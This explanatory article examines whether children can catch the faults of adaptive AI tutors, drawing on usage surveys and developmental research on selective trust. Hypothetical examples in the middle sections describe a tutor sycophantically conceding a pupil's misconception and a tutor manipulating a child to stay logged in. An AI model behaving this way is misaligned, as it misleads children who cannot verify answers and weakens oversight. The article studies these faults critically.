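# Children as overseers of adaptive AI tutors: what developmental psychology predicts

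## What would it mean for a child to oversee an AI tutor?

An adaptive AI tutor is a teaching program that changes its questions, explanations or tone in response to the individual pupil. Earlier tutors picked from exercises that people had written and checked. Most new ones use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write explanations on the spot. Children often use them with no adult watching, so the pupil is the first person, and sometimes the only one, who can catch a fault. How well children can do that is partly a question for developmental psychologists, who have long run experiments on how children decide whom to believe.

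In a hypothetical fractions lesson, an AI tutor asks a ten-year-old which is larger, 3/8 or 1/3, and she picks 3/8. The tutor replies, "Good try, but thirds are bigger pieces than eighths, so 1/3 is larger," and gives her an easier question. She types "ok" and goes on. But her answer was right, because 3/8 is 9/24 and 1/3 is 8/24. The tutor was right that one third is more than one eighth, but it ignored that there are three eighths. The best models of 2026 would rarely get this comparison wrong. Mistakes are more likely when the material is harder, the tutor misreads a photograph of homework, or the model is a cheaper one.

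### How the tutor works

The language model writes the tutor's replies. It computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text and then adjust it, often using ratings from people who compare its replies. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which prevents many mistakes. But nothing outside the model checks the reply about thirds and eighths unless the developer has connected a calculator or an answer key.

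A general-purpose model tends to answer a homework question by giving the solution. To make it teach, the developer places instructions before everything the pupil types. These state the year group and topic, and tell the model to give hints before answers and use a friendly tone. The pupil normally does not see them. Some developers also train the model itself for teaching. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, give Google's LearnLM as an example, and warn that this training does not by itself stop a model from giving in when a pupil pushes back.

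The tutor also keeps a record of which questions the pupil has seen, which she got right, and how many hints she took. Adam Dubé, a learning scientist at McGill University, told the non-profit Children and Screens in an interview for a guide to AI in education that school AI systems can also log where a pupil is, at what time, and what other devices are nearby.

These parts form a loop. The pupil replies, the program judges the reply, the judgement changes the record, and the record shapes the next question and its wording. In some tutors the record is a written summary that goes back into the model's input. In others it is a number, which can be computed with a long-established method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the record puts the girl's chance of having mastered fraction comparison at 60%, pupils who have mastered it slip one time in ten, and those who have not guess right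 one time in five. Her right answer should raise the estimate to 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 87%. Because the tutor marked it wrong, the estimate instead falls to 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 16%. (The full method then adds a little for what she may have learned from the attempt.) She now gets easier questions and more hints, with no explanation on the screen.

### How many children use AI for schoolwork

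The best recent figures by age come from the United States, where the non-profit Common Sense Media commissioned a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) gives the share of AI users who use it for schoolwork. Multiplying that by the share of children who use AI gives a rough figure for all children.

| Age | Use AI at all | Of AI users, use it for schoolwork | Of all children, use it for schoolwork | Of AI users, use it for schoolwork daily |
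|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 81% | 74% | about 60% | 12% |
| 13–15 | 89% | 91% | about 81% | 24% |
| 16–17 | 92% | 94% | about 86% | 30% |

These numbers are high because the survey counted many things as AI, including the summaries at the top of search results. Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, found that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, and that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help. Not all parents know about their teenager's chatbot use, since about half said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, found that 70% of the same age group used some AI tool for schoolwork. Some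 of the gap between 54% and 70% is probably due to growth in use, and some is certainly due to differences in the questions' wording.

The most reliable international figures are for 15-year-olds and come from the PISA tests, which the OECD runs in 91 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% never or almost never use them for the kinds of schoolwork the questionnaire covered.

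Figures for younger children are patchier and seldom isolate schoolwork. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, found that 45% of children aged 9 and 10 in 17 European countries had used generative AI for some purpose in the past month, compared with 86% of those aged 15 and 16. Among the 9- and 10-year-olds, the share ranged from 9% in Ireland to 70% in Italy and higher elsewhere, though several countries surveyed only a few dozen children of that age. In Britain, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the regulator Ofcom, gives a figure of 56% for those aged 8 to 17, again for any purpose. There is little data on children under eight, though Dubé's research suggests that over half of Canadian families with children between kindergarten and grade four use AI-enabled maths apps every week. At that age a parent or teacher has usually picked the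 app, and the child may not know it uses AI.

Of the American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general chatbots and 14% use dedicated tutors such as Khanmigo. Most are therefore using a chatbot without the teaching instructions described above, unless they think to type some.

### Where the product leans on the child

A user can check an AI tutor by noticing a fault, objecting to it in the conversation, rating or reporting the reply, or quitting the product. Each of these depends on something a child may not have.

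A child overseeing an AI tutor must first notice its mistakes, and few children seem ready to do so. Only 35% of the American 9-to-17-year-olds knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and Ofcom found that few British children questioned the accuracy of AI tools. Even a child who knows that AI makes mistakes may be unable to tell whether a particular answer is one, according to Ying Xu, who studies AI and learning at Harvard, in the Children and Screens guide.

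The model processes an objection as more text. If the girl had written "but I drew it and 3/8 is bigger", a decent model would very likely have corrected itself. But it may also change its answer when a pupil's objection is wrong.

Ratings and reports go to the developer, who can use them to find faults and adjust the model. But a thumbs-up records that the user liked the reply, and a child may very much like a wrong correction that they believe. The nearest evidence on reporting concerns unsuitable content. Among American children whom a chatbot had shown something they felt was not OK, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. Those children had noticed a problem, but a child who believes a tutor's mistaken correction about fractions doesn't know there is anything to report.

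A pupil whose school has put an AI tutor on every laptop will find it much harder to stop using it than an adult with a subscription would. Dubé describes AI tools appearing in classrooms across whole districts without teachers having a say. Habit also makes stopping harder. Among children who use AI for homework every day, 28% told Common Sense Media that they find it hard to start or finish homework without it.

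Quite often the AI checks the child's work instead. In the spring survey, 43% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have it check their answers after they finish an assignment.

### What an overseer needs

To oversee a tutor, a person needs access to the ground truth (the correct answer or the real quality of a piece of work) that doesn't depend on what the tutor says. They must also pay enough attention to notice when the tutor departs from it, and have the will and the power to act. An examiner with a marking key and the authority to change a grade meets these conditions.

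A learner usually does not know the right answer, since a pupil who could reliably tell which fraction was larger would not need the lesson. Kasneci and Kasneci call tutoring "high-trust and low-verification" for much this reason. Even a beginner can verify some answers by multiplying back to check a division, running a program to see whether it works, shading two bars to compare 3/8 with 1/3, or looking in the textbook. But it is much harder to verify a tutor's comments on the argument of a history essay. In experiments, children judge answers poorly when they do not know the solution.

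Schools can train attention, and some do. Across OECD countries, about six in ten 15-year-olds said that lessons had required them to assess the quality of AI-generated information. American figures depend heavily on the question. 51% of the 9-to-17-year-olds had heard from their school or a teacher about how to tell whether AI information is accurate, but only 26% of the 13-to-17-year-olds ticked this as something a teacher had discussed in class. Evaluating information may also be harder to teach than technical skills. Across 19 European countries, the fuller survey from EU Kids Online (2026) found that children's ability to evaluate online information was less developed than their technical skills.

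Willingness to act is a separate requirement. The girl in the example had the right answer but gave it up at the first friendly contradiction. When a child cannot meet one of these requirements, external oversight has to meet it, through checks by teachers, parents, developers, independent testers, regulators or automated monitors.

### Error, sycophancy and manipulation

The overseer should look for different things depending on the fault. The fractions mistake is an *error*, meaning that the tutor's output is wrong and would have been wrong whatever the girl wanted to hear.

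*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a pupil had picked 1/3 and the tutor had rightly corrected her. She replies that her notes say 1/3 and asks the tutor not to tell her she is wrong, and the tutor then says that, in a way, she has a point. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term only for this kind of retreat under pressure, while the broader definition also includes unprompted, unearned praise. They consider the objection that some softness is good teaching, since harsh correction can discourage pupils and a tutor should respect a class teacher's conventions. They reply that warmth and caution are fine, but that the tutor fails when it endorses or blurs a misconception it ought to correct. That seems right, but a pupil who does not know the answer may find it hard to tell a kind correction from a kind concession.

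*Manipulation* is influencing a child's beliefs or choices by means that bypass the child's judgement, for an end the child does not see. For example, a tutor whose maker earns more the longer a child stays might tell her, as she tries to log off, that it will be lonely without her. Everything it taught her about fractions could still be correct. An overseer can find errors with an answer key. Finding sycophancy also requires knowing what the tutor would have told a pupil who believed the opposite, and anyone who does not know what the product is for may miss manipulation.

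### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a child sees 20 answers from a tutor, 4 of them wrong, and flags 3 of the wrong ones. Her *hit rate*, the share of wrong answers she flags, is 75%. If she also flags 4 of the 16 right answers, her *false-alarm rate*, the share of right answers she flags, is 25%. Both rates are necessary because a child who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate but is no use as a check. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since a child who flags nothing judges 16 of the 20 answers correctly but catches no errors.

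False alarms matter more when the tutor is more accurate. If the same child checks 200 answers from a tutor that is wrong only 2% of the time, she flags 3 of the 4 wrong answers and 49 of the 196 right ones. Only 3 of her 52 objections are correct, so a teacher who looked into all of them would soon stop doing so.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the source is on the question at hand. A child with it relies on the tutor for spelling, where the tutor is nearly always right, and hesitates when it has had to read her handwriting from a photograph. General suspicion is not calibration, because it raises both hits (errors she catches) and false alarms (correct answers she doubts).

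### Why adaptivity makes checking harder

Every pupil in a class sees the same misprint in a textbook. If each of 30 pupils has a 5% chance of spotting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Real classmates share misconceptions, so the true figure is lower, but once one pupil speaks up, the whole class gets the correction. An adaptive tutor gives pupils different questions depending on their records, so its mistake may appear on only one pupil's screen, and then the chance that anyone spots it is 5%.

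Her teacher is not much better able to catch the tutor's mistake. If the teacher retypes the question, the tutor may well give the right answer, because the model picks its words partly at random and the teacher's session lacks the earlier conversation. The class summary just lists her as weak at comparing fractions. Deliberate testing runs into the same difficulty. Kasneci and Kasneci had to turn 360 misconceptions into 3,240 test dialogues to see how tutors respond to pupils of differing confidence under three kinds of pressure.

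## How do children decide which people to believe, and how does this change with age?

The girl with the fractions question could not check the tutor's reasoning, but she could judge the tutor by how often it had been right before, or by how sure or kind it seemed. Psychologists call any source that tells a child something an *informant*, and they call believing some informants more than others because of such cues *selective trust*. They developed their methods for studying it with people and later tried them with robots and voice assistants.

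### The two-informant experiment

A child watches a film in which a man puts a brush on a table between two women. One woman calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. After three or four familiar objects, the man brings out something the child has never seen, such as part of a lawn sprinkler, and the women give it different made-up names, perhaps "dax" and "wug". The child cannot know which name is right, so she can only judge by how accurately each woman named the earlier objects.

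The researcher can then ask three kinds of question. An *ask* question comes before the women name the new object, and the child chooses which of them to ask. An *endorse* question comes afterwards, and the child says whether the object is a dax or a wug. A *judgement* question is about the women themselves, for example which of them was not very good at answering. A child who ignores the records will pick the better informant half the time, so researchers compare the results with 50%.

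This task is easier than overseeing a tutor because the child already knows the truth about the brush and hears two people contradict each other, so she can tell that someone must be wrong. A pupil alone with a tutor may neither know the right answer nor hear anyone contradict the tutor.

### How many mistakes children forgive

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied how often each woman was right. Each woman named four familiar objects, so a woman with 75% accuracy made one mistake. They ran two experiments and analysed the answers of 92 children aged three and four. The table shows how often the children chose the more accurate woman, and "chance" marks results that the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

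| Accuracy of the two informants | Age 3, whom to ask | Age 3, whom to believe | Age 4, whom to ask | Age 4, whom to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, first experiment | 61% (chance) | 50% (chance) | 85% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, second experiment | 58% (chance) | 55% (chance) | 72% | 69% |
| 75% v 25% | 49% (chance) | 51% (chance) | 53% (chance) | 62% |

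Three-year-olds succeeded only when one woman had a perfect record. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children of this age trust everyone at first, then stop trusting anyone who makes a single mistake, so they cannot choose between two women who have both made mistakes. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected when asked which woman was not very good, because they thought neither was very good. The researchers' account doesn't fit one result from the 75% v 25% condition, where three-year-olds could say which woman had been better but did not use this when deciding whom to believe.

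Four-year-olds tended to believe the more accurate woman in every condition, but in the hardest one they did so only 62% of the time. A group would get that score if its members relied on the women's past accuracy for about a quarter of their choices and guessed at random for the rest.

Four-year-olds may decide whom to trust by simply counting each person's mistakes. In the 75% v 0% condition, one woman made one mistake and the other made four. In the 75% v 25% condition, they made one and three. The gap is smaller in the second condition, and four-year-olds did worse there. But a child who tracked the *proportion* of wrong answers would behave in much the same way. Pasquini and colleagues suggest separating the two strategies by comparing an informant who gets four of eight answers right with one who gets none of four right. Both make four mistakes, so a child who only counts mistakes would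 trust them equally.

The difference matters for a source that answers many questions. A tutor that has made four mistakes in 200 answers is 98% accurate, yet a child who counts mistakes would trust it no more than a classmate who answered four questions and got them all wrong. The three-year-olds' rule is even worse suited to such a tutor, since a child following it would stop trusting the tutor after the first mistake.

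### What changes at about four

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined many experiments of this type in three meta-analyses covering ages three to six. Sobel and Finiasz (2020) summarise the results in *How Children Learn From Others*. In the first analysis, children preferred the more knowledgeable informant, and they seemed to get markedly better at this at age four. The second found that children were also swayed by social traits, such as whether the informant was attractive or belonged to their own group, with no clear change by age. The third covered experiments in which knowledge and social traits favoured different informants. Children showed no overall preference about whom to ask, but they more often believed the knowledgeable informant, and older children were only marginally more likely to do so. There is therefore fairly good evidence that children get better at using accuracy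 around age four, but only weak evidence that accuracy starts to outweigh social traits at that age.

Sobel and Finiasz also ran their own analysis of 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 children, most of them between two and six. When informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children believed the more accurate or expert one 67% of the time on average. The average was 77% when social cues favoured the same informant and 55% when they favoured the other. This last case resembles a child choosing between a friendly tutor that is wrong and a brusque teacher who is right.

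In the same analysis, children improved with age at choosing whom to *ask* and at judging who was better, but not at choosing whom to *believe*. Tong and colleagues did find that children improved with age at choosing whom to believe. Sobel and Finiasz think the results may differ because they included children under three and treated age as continuous. If they are right, very young children can use a person's record before they can reason about it. Choosing whom to ask is closer to what an overseer does, because a pupil who doubts her tutor must decide to take the question to someone else.

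### Default trust or early vigilance

*Default trust* is the tendency to accept what one is told when there is no evidence against the informant. Three-year-olds sometimes keep believing an informant despite such evidence. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) had three-year-olds search for a sticker. An experimenter told some of them the wrong location, and others watched her put an arrow on it. All of the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement kept being fooled. In a second study, children who could see and hear the deceptive speaker were more likely to be misled than children who could only hear her.

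Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, describe experiments in which three-year-olds still followed a misleading adult after eight false hints. In other experiments, children between two and four did so even when they had an incentive not to, or when the experimenter had introduced the person as a "big liar". Such trust may be useful on the whole. Woolley and Ghossainy (2013), in *Revisiting the fantasy reality distinction*, cite the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that children could not learn as fast as they do if they were sceptical of what adults tell them.

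Other psychologists interpret the evidence as showing that children are vigilant from an early age. Ma (2021), in an undergraduate thesis, cites studies in which infants stared at a speaker who called a cup a shoe, and toddlers protested aloud. On this view, even infants compare what they hear with what they already know, and children seem gullible mainly because they know so little. Sobel and Finiasz's finding that belief in the better informant does not improve between ages two and six fits this view. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* cites another result that fits it, in which seeing an adult be unreliable just once reversed young children's initial credulity.

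The best way to distinguish between the two views is to have an informant contradict something the child has seen. According to *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), three-year-olds often defer to the informant, while four- and five-year-olds tend to rely on their own observations. This favours default trust at three and vigilance soon after. But on either view, a pupil who is learning something new will probably accept the tutor's answer.

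A tutor is also usually the only informant in the conversation. In experiments by Vanderbilt and colleagues (2014), preschoolers who had met only one informant relied on her even when she had been inaccurate. Across the larger set of studies that Sobel and Finiasz analysed, whether children had met one informant or two made little difference by age four. They caution that few of the studies used a single informant for the ask and judgement questions, so this is not settled.

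Children may also agree aloud with something they do not believe. *The Quest for Truth* (2025) describes an experiment in which some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found it was false. Depending on the experimenter, 29% or 43% of these children endorsed the claim anyway. When the girl typed "ok" to her tutor, she may have changed her mind about 3/8 or she may only have been polite, and the tutor's record would look the same either way.

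### How much a confident manner counts

Preschoolers tend to believe people who sound sure. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested whether a speaker's past mistakes weaken this tendency in 96 four- and five-year-olds. Half the children heard two women make conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals, one confidently and one hesitantly, and sided with the confident woman 59% of the time. The other half first heard the confident woman make obvious mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman got the same facts right. When these children then heard the claims about unfamiliar animals, they sided with the confident woman about 40% of the time.

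In the second group, the younger half, aged up to about five, split evenly between the two women, while the older half followed the confident one only 32% of the time. Forgetting does not explain why the younger children favored neither woman, because 35 of the 48 children in the group could still say who had been right, and those who could not were spread across both halves.

It is harder to judge whether someone's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure when she is right and unsure when she is likely to be wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, told five- and six-year-olds and adults about two witnesses who named different culprits for a broken window. Both witnesses were sure that the day had been sunny. One was also sure that the ball was red, while the other thought it might be blue. At first, both children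 and adults tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything. Then they learned that the day had been sunny but the ball was white. Each witness had now been right once and wrong once, but only one had been sure of her mistake. The adults switched to the witness who had hedged, but the children did not. Adults who did a second task at the same time answered like the children.

Results from later studies differ on when children start to use calibration. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, found signs of it in four- and five-year-olds. In one experiment, 84 children aged four to eight watched two women state with equal confidence what was in some closed boxes, although only one had looked inside. The children later preferred to learn new animal names from the woman who had looked, choosing her 58% of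 the time, and older children did no better than younger ones. But when both women were hesitant, even seven- and eight-year-olds did not favor the one who had good reason to hesitate.

In a study by Gelpí and colleagues, informants said which of two blocks was better at making a machine play music, and four-year-olds then saw evidence that the informants were wrong. The children considered how accurate an informant had been but not whether her confidence had matched her knowledge, while adults considered both.

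Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. The children in Birch and colleagues' boxes experiment could succeed by noticing that one woman had no way of knowing the answer. Those in the other two studies had to compare how sure a speaker had sounded with whether her claim turned out to be right. A pupil usually faces the second, harder task, because nothing on the screen shows whether the tutor had good grounds for its answer.

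Children are also slow to give credit for admitting ignorance. Birch and colleagues describe a study by Kominsky and colleagues in which one person gave an exact number for the leaves on all the trees in the world, and another said that nobody could answer precisely. Only children older than nine picked the second person as the better expert. Birch and colleagues point out that even these children may just have disliked the absurd number. Either way, a young pupil may trust a tutor that bluffs over one that says it is unsure.

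In most of these experiments, children must choose between two answers. Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025), in *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, let them reject both. They asked 92 children aged five to ten to work out which of four monsters had broken the rules. The monsters differed in size or in the number of some feature, such as spots, and two witnesses gave evidence. When one witness was surer than the other, children of all ages tended to favour her answer. When the witnesses disagreed but were equally confident, the eight- to ten-year-olds chose the monster in between on 48% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Younger children spread their choices more evenly. So children already weigh confidence at five, and become able to combine two views into a third at about eight. Combining views helps when the truth is likely to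 lie between them, but not when one of them is correct, as when a tutor says that 7 × 8 is 54 and a classmate says 56.

### The order in which the abilities appear

The table lists the age at which researchers have found each ability. The ages are approximate and describe groups, so many children will show an ability earlier or later.

| Age | What children can do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Copy someone who looks confident rather than unsure | Birch and colleagues |
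| 3 | Prefer someone with no mistakes to someone with several | Pasquini and colleagues |
| 4 | Choose between two people who have both made mistakes | Pasquini and colleagues |
| 5 | Prefer a hesitant person who was right to a confident one who was wrong | Brosseau-Liard and colleagues |
| 7 | Prefer people who do not claim more certainty than they have grounds for | Gelpí and colleagues |
| 8 | Combine two equally confident views into a new answer | Baer and colleagues |
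| Over 9 | Choose someone who admits that a question has no knowable answer over someone who invents one | Birch and colleagues |

Children can avoid an unreliable person without understanding why she is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues tested whether selective trust depends on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. They used a crayon box that had birthday candles in it. A child who expects a newcomer to know about the candles does not yet grasp that people can hold false beliefs. The 18 children who got every question of this kind wrong still answered 70% of the trust questions correctly when one woman was always right and the other always wrong. Other researchers have found a link between the two abilities, so it is still unclear whether selective trust depends partly on theory of mind.

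Children also need to monitor their own knowledge. Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood*, review evidence that learners keep their beliefs when they feel certain and look for more information when they don't, and that infants do this before they can talk about it. Taking another person's knowledge into account at the same time is harder. In an experiment that Baer and colleagues describe, children aged four to six judged the position of a marker through a clear or blurry screen, then heard someone else's answer. They changed their own answer only when their screen was blurry, and how well the other person could see did not affect how much they changed it. A pupil who behaves like this will defer to a tutor mostly on material she finds difficult, whether or not the tutor is any better at it.

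Calibrated trust also requires knowing what an informant is good at, and even three-year-olds can do some of this. After meeting one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them, they took naming questions to the first and broken toys to the second. But Hermes and colleagues show that this depends on the choice children face. Preschoolers matched each person to the right problem when one was strong and the other knowledgeable, but when the only difference was that one person was stronger, they also expected that person to know more object names.

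Hermes and colleagues explain this with two kinds of thinking. One is a fast shortcut, which is to trust whoever seems better overall. The other is slower reasoning about who is good at what, which children use when the shortcut gives no clear answer and they have the necessary knowledge and concentration. The researchers predict that adults will also use the shortcut when they are distracted or in a hurry. An AI tutor that spells better than anyone the child knows clearly seems better overall, so the child may well trust it about history too. The evidence that Hermes and colleagues review is from preschoolers, and it does not show at what age children reliably doubt an expert who makes claims outside their field.

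By five, children can also revise what they have accepted. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, showed 42 five-year-olds two speakers who each pointed to a different object and called it the "Mido". The children then found out which speaker named ordinary things correctly. Asked again which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 picked the reliable speaker's object, and 16 of those 29 gave her reliability as their reason. So a pupil who catches a tutor in a mistake might also start to doubt its earlier answers. But a pupil often has no alternative answer to switch to, unlike the children in this study.

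Few of the children in these experiments were at the ages when AI use for schoolwork is highest. The studies that Sobel and Finiasz analysed mostly involved children between two and five. Baer and colleagues tested children only up to age ten, and Gelpí and colleagues tested no one between four-year-olds and adults. Birch and colleagues included children up to twelve in one experiment, but the average age in their oldest group was just under nine. None of this work shows how a 15-year-old weighs confidence against accuracy. Tenney and colleagues' results with distracted adults suggest that a confident manner can still sway people after they grow up, so it may also sway a teenager doing homework late at night.

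### One skill or several?

A child's "critical thinking" about whom to believe does not appear to be one ability that grows with age. If it were, children who were good at spotting inaccurate speakers should also tend to be good at discounting people who lacked the relevant information. *Savvy or Haphazard*, a set of studies from the University of Ottawa, tested this with 176 children aged three to six. The tasks asked them to choose informants by past accuracy, by confidence or by whether the person had been able to see the thing in question. Children's scores on the different tasks were mostly uncorrelated. Tests of theory of mind and of executive function (the ability to hold information in mind and resist impulses) did not predict any of them.

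This could mean that there is no general skill, only separate habits that happen to develop over the same years. But the tasks may also be poor measures of individual children. Many selective-trust tasks give each child only four choices between two options, and a child who guesses will get at least three right nearly a third of the time. Suppose two tasks would correlate at 0.5 if researchers could measure both perfectly, but only 30% of the variation in each set of scores reflects lasting differences between children. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.15, which is easy to miss in studies of this size. Gelpí and colleagues cite evidence that a child's preference for confident informants is only moderately stable over time, which is consistent with poor measurement. Hermes and colleagues report that children with better executive function did better at matching people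 to problems, so the Ottawa result may not hold for every task.

On either explanation, four-year-olds as a group are still better than three-year-olds at using accuracy to decide whom to believe. But the Ottawa studies undermine any inference from a child's performance on one task to the same child's performance on another. A teacher who sees a pupil catch a tutor's spelling mistake cannot conclude that the pupil will also notice when the tutor is confidently wrong about history. A school also could not use one short test of this kind to decide which pupils can safely work with an AI tutor on their own.

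## Do children judge robots, voice assistants and chatbots as they judge people?

By about age five, children mostly judge machines as they judge people. Psychologists have rerun the experiments on selective trust with a machine in place of one or more of the people. Five-year-olds tend to believe whichever informant has been right before, even when that informant is a robot and the other one is a woman. Three- and four-year-olds also notice when a machine is wrong, though several studies have found them more lenient with people. Older children think of machines as less human than younger children do, yet they often prefer machines as sources of facts.

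Most of the robots in these experiments are the same model, Nao, which is 58 centimetres tall and has a head, arms, legs and a synthetic voice. The researchers script everything it says.

### Younger children forgive people more than machines

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched a Nao robot or a human adult name familiar objects, such as a ball, either correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then gave made-up names to unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted those names. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman who played the human informant matched her movements to the robot's. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so the child would not feel pressed to agree with the informant.

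Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the robot or woman had made mistakes, the older half of the children (above about four and a half) distrusted both to a similar degree, but the younger half trusted the robot less than the woman. Each child met only one of the two, so the younger children seem to have trusted the woman by default and not fully extended that trust to the robot.

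The age difference is less certain than the other findings. *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow, appears to describe the same experiment, but it reports that the sample as a whole judged the inaccurate robot more harshly than the inaccurate human. Dividing 120 children by informant, accuracy and age leaves only about 15 in each group. The data also come from 2017 and 2018, and the researchers think children who grow up with smart machines may come to see them as reliable.

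A more recent study in China also found that children were lenient towards people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 children, averaging just over four years old, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but generally trusted the human even after mistakes. A young child who recognises an AI tutor's mistakes may therefore judge them more strictly than a teacher's.

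### When the robot is right and the person is wrong

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed Canadian children aged three and five a video in which a Nao robot named familiar objects correctly and a young woman named them incorrectly. She called a car a book and a cup a dog, according to *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), a press release about the study. Both then offered made-up names for things like the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds mostly accepted the robot's names, while three-year-olds accepted the robot's and the woman's equally.

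Pasquini and colleagues found that when both informants are women, three-year-olds side about two times in three with the one who is always right. The three-year-olds' even split between an accurate robot and an inaccurate woman therefore suggests that the robot's accuracy and the woman's being human roughly cancelled out. The five-year-olds did not mistake the robot for a person. When asked what was inside it, they tended to choose gears over organs, while three-year-olds showed no clear preference. Baumann and colleagues got the same results with new groups of children and Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck.

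Three-year-olds may know that a robot is the better source and still not follow it. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. Three-year-olds later asked the robot for help finding a hidden toy more often than they asked the human. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports two studies with informants that gestured but did not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the robot, although it showed few signs of having a mind.

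Studies disagree about whether children prefer robots or humans when both have a good record. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds picked the robot more often than the human when both had been reliable. Younger children leaned towards the robot and older ones towards the human, which is hard to reconcile with the leniency that younger children in Singapore and China showed towards people. The children in this experiment also tended to think that the robot made mistakes by accident and the human made them on purpose, which would be a reason to forgive the robot.

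Nearly all of these experiments use object names. *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?* (Mao, 2025), an Oxford master's dissertation, added physical science, life science and mathematics. In it, 107 Chinese children aged four to six heard a robot and a woman contradict each other about familiar facts, such as whether ice melts when it gets hot. The robot was always right for some children, and the woman was for the others. The two then disagreed about something the child could not know, such as whether an unfamiliar red object would float.

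Children tended to believe the accurate informant in every subject, but less consistently in science. When the robot had been accurate, they accepted its answer 87% of the time for object names and 71% to 75% of the time for the other subjects. When the woman had been accurate, they accepted hers 77% of the time for object names and 64% for physical science. When the children who had seen the accurate woman were asked whom they would *consult* about physical science, they split evenly between her and the robot, which had always been wrong. Mao suggests that they found the subject hard and were unsure whom to ask. They may also have assumed that a machine knows about physical things. Either way, they relied least on the informants' records in a subject they probably found difficult, which is where pupils most need a tutor.

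### Does the machine need to seem to have a mind?

Some psychologists think young children judge a machine by its accuracy only if they believe it can think and decide for itself, a quality researchers call *psychological agency*. *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018) reported that three-year-olds trusted an accurate machine over an inaccurate one, especially when they thought the machines had agency.

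*What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) reports the work in full. In the first study, 60 three-year-olds watched two Nao robots answer a woman's questions about familiar objects. The children preferred to learn from the robot that had been right, especially if they thought the robots could make decisions. In the second study, 47 other children saw two faceless machines that spoke in the same voice when a hand pulled a string. These children knew which machine had been right but did not consistently trust it, and their beliefs about its agency made no difference.

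Unlike the robots, the sea urchins had no face, did not interact with the woman and spoke only when somebody pulled the string, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A face is probably not essential, because the children in Geng and colleagues' study judged voice assistants by their accuracy. In that study too, children's beliefs about agency helped to explain how much they trusted the assistants. Chatbots hold conversations, which may be enough to suggest agency.

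Older children seem to care less about a machine's agency than about its knowledge. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) found no link between trust and perceived agency in children aged four to seven, but children who believed the robot knew the answers to many questions trusted it more. Adults who saw the robot as having a mind trusted it less.

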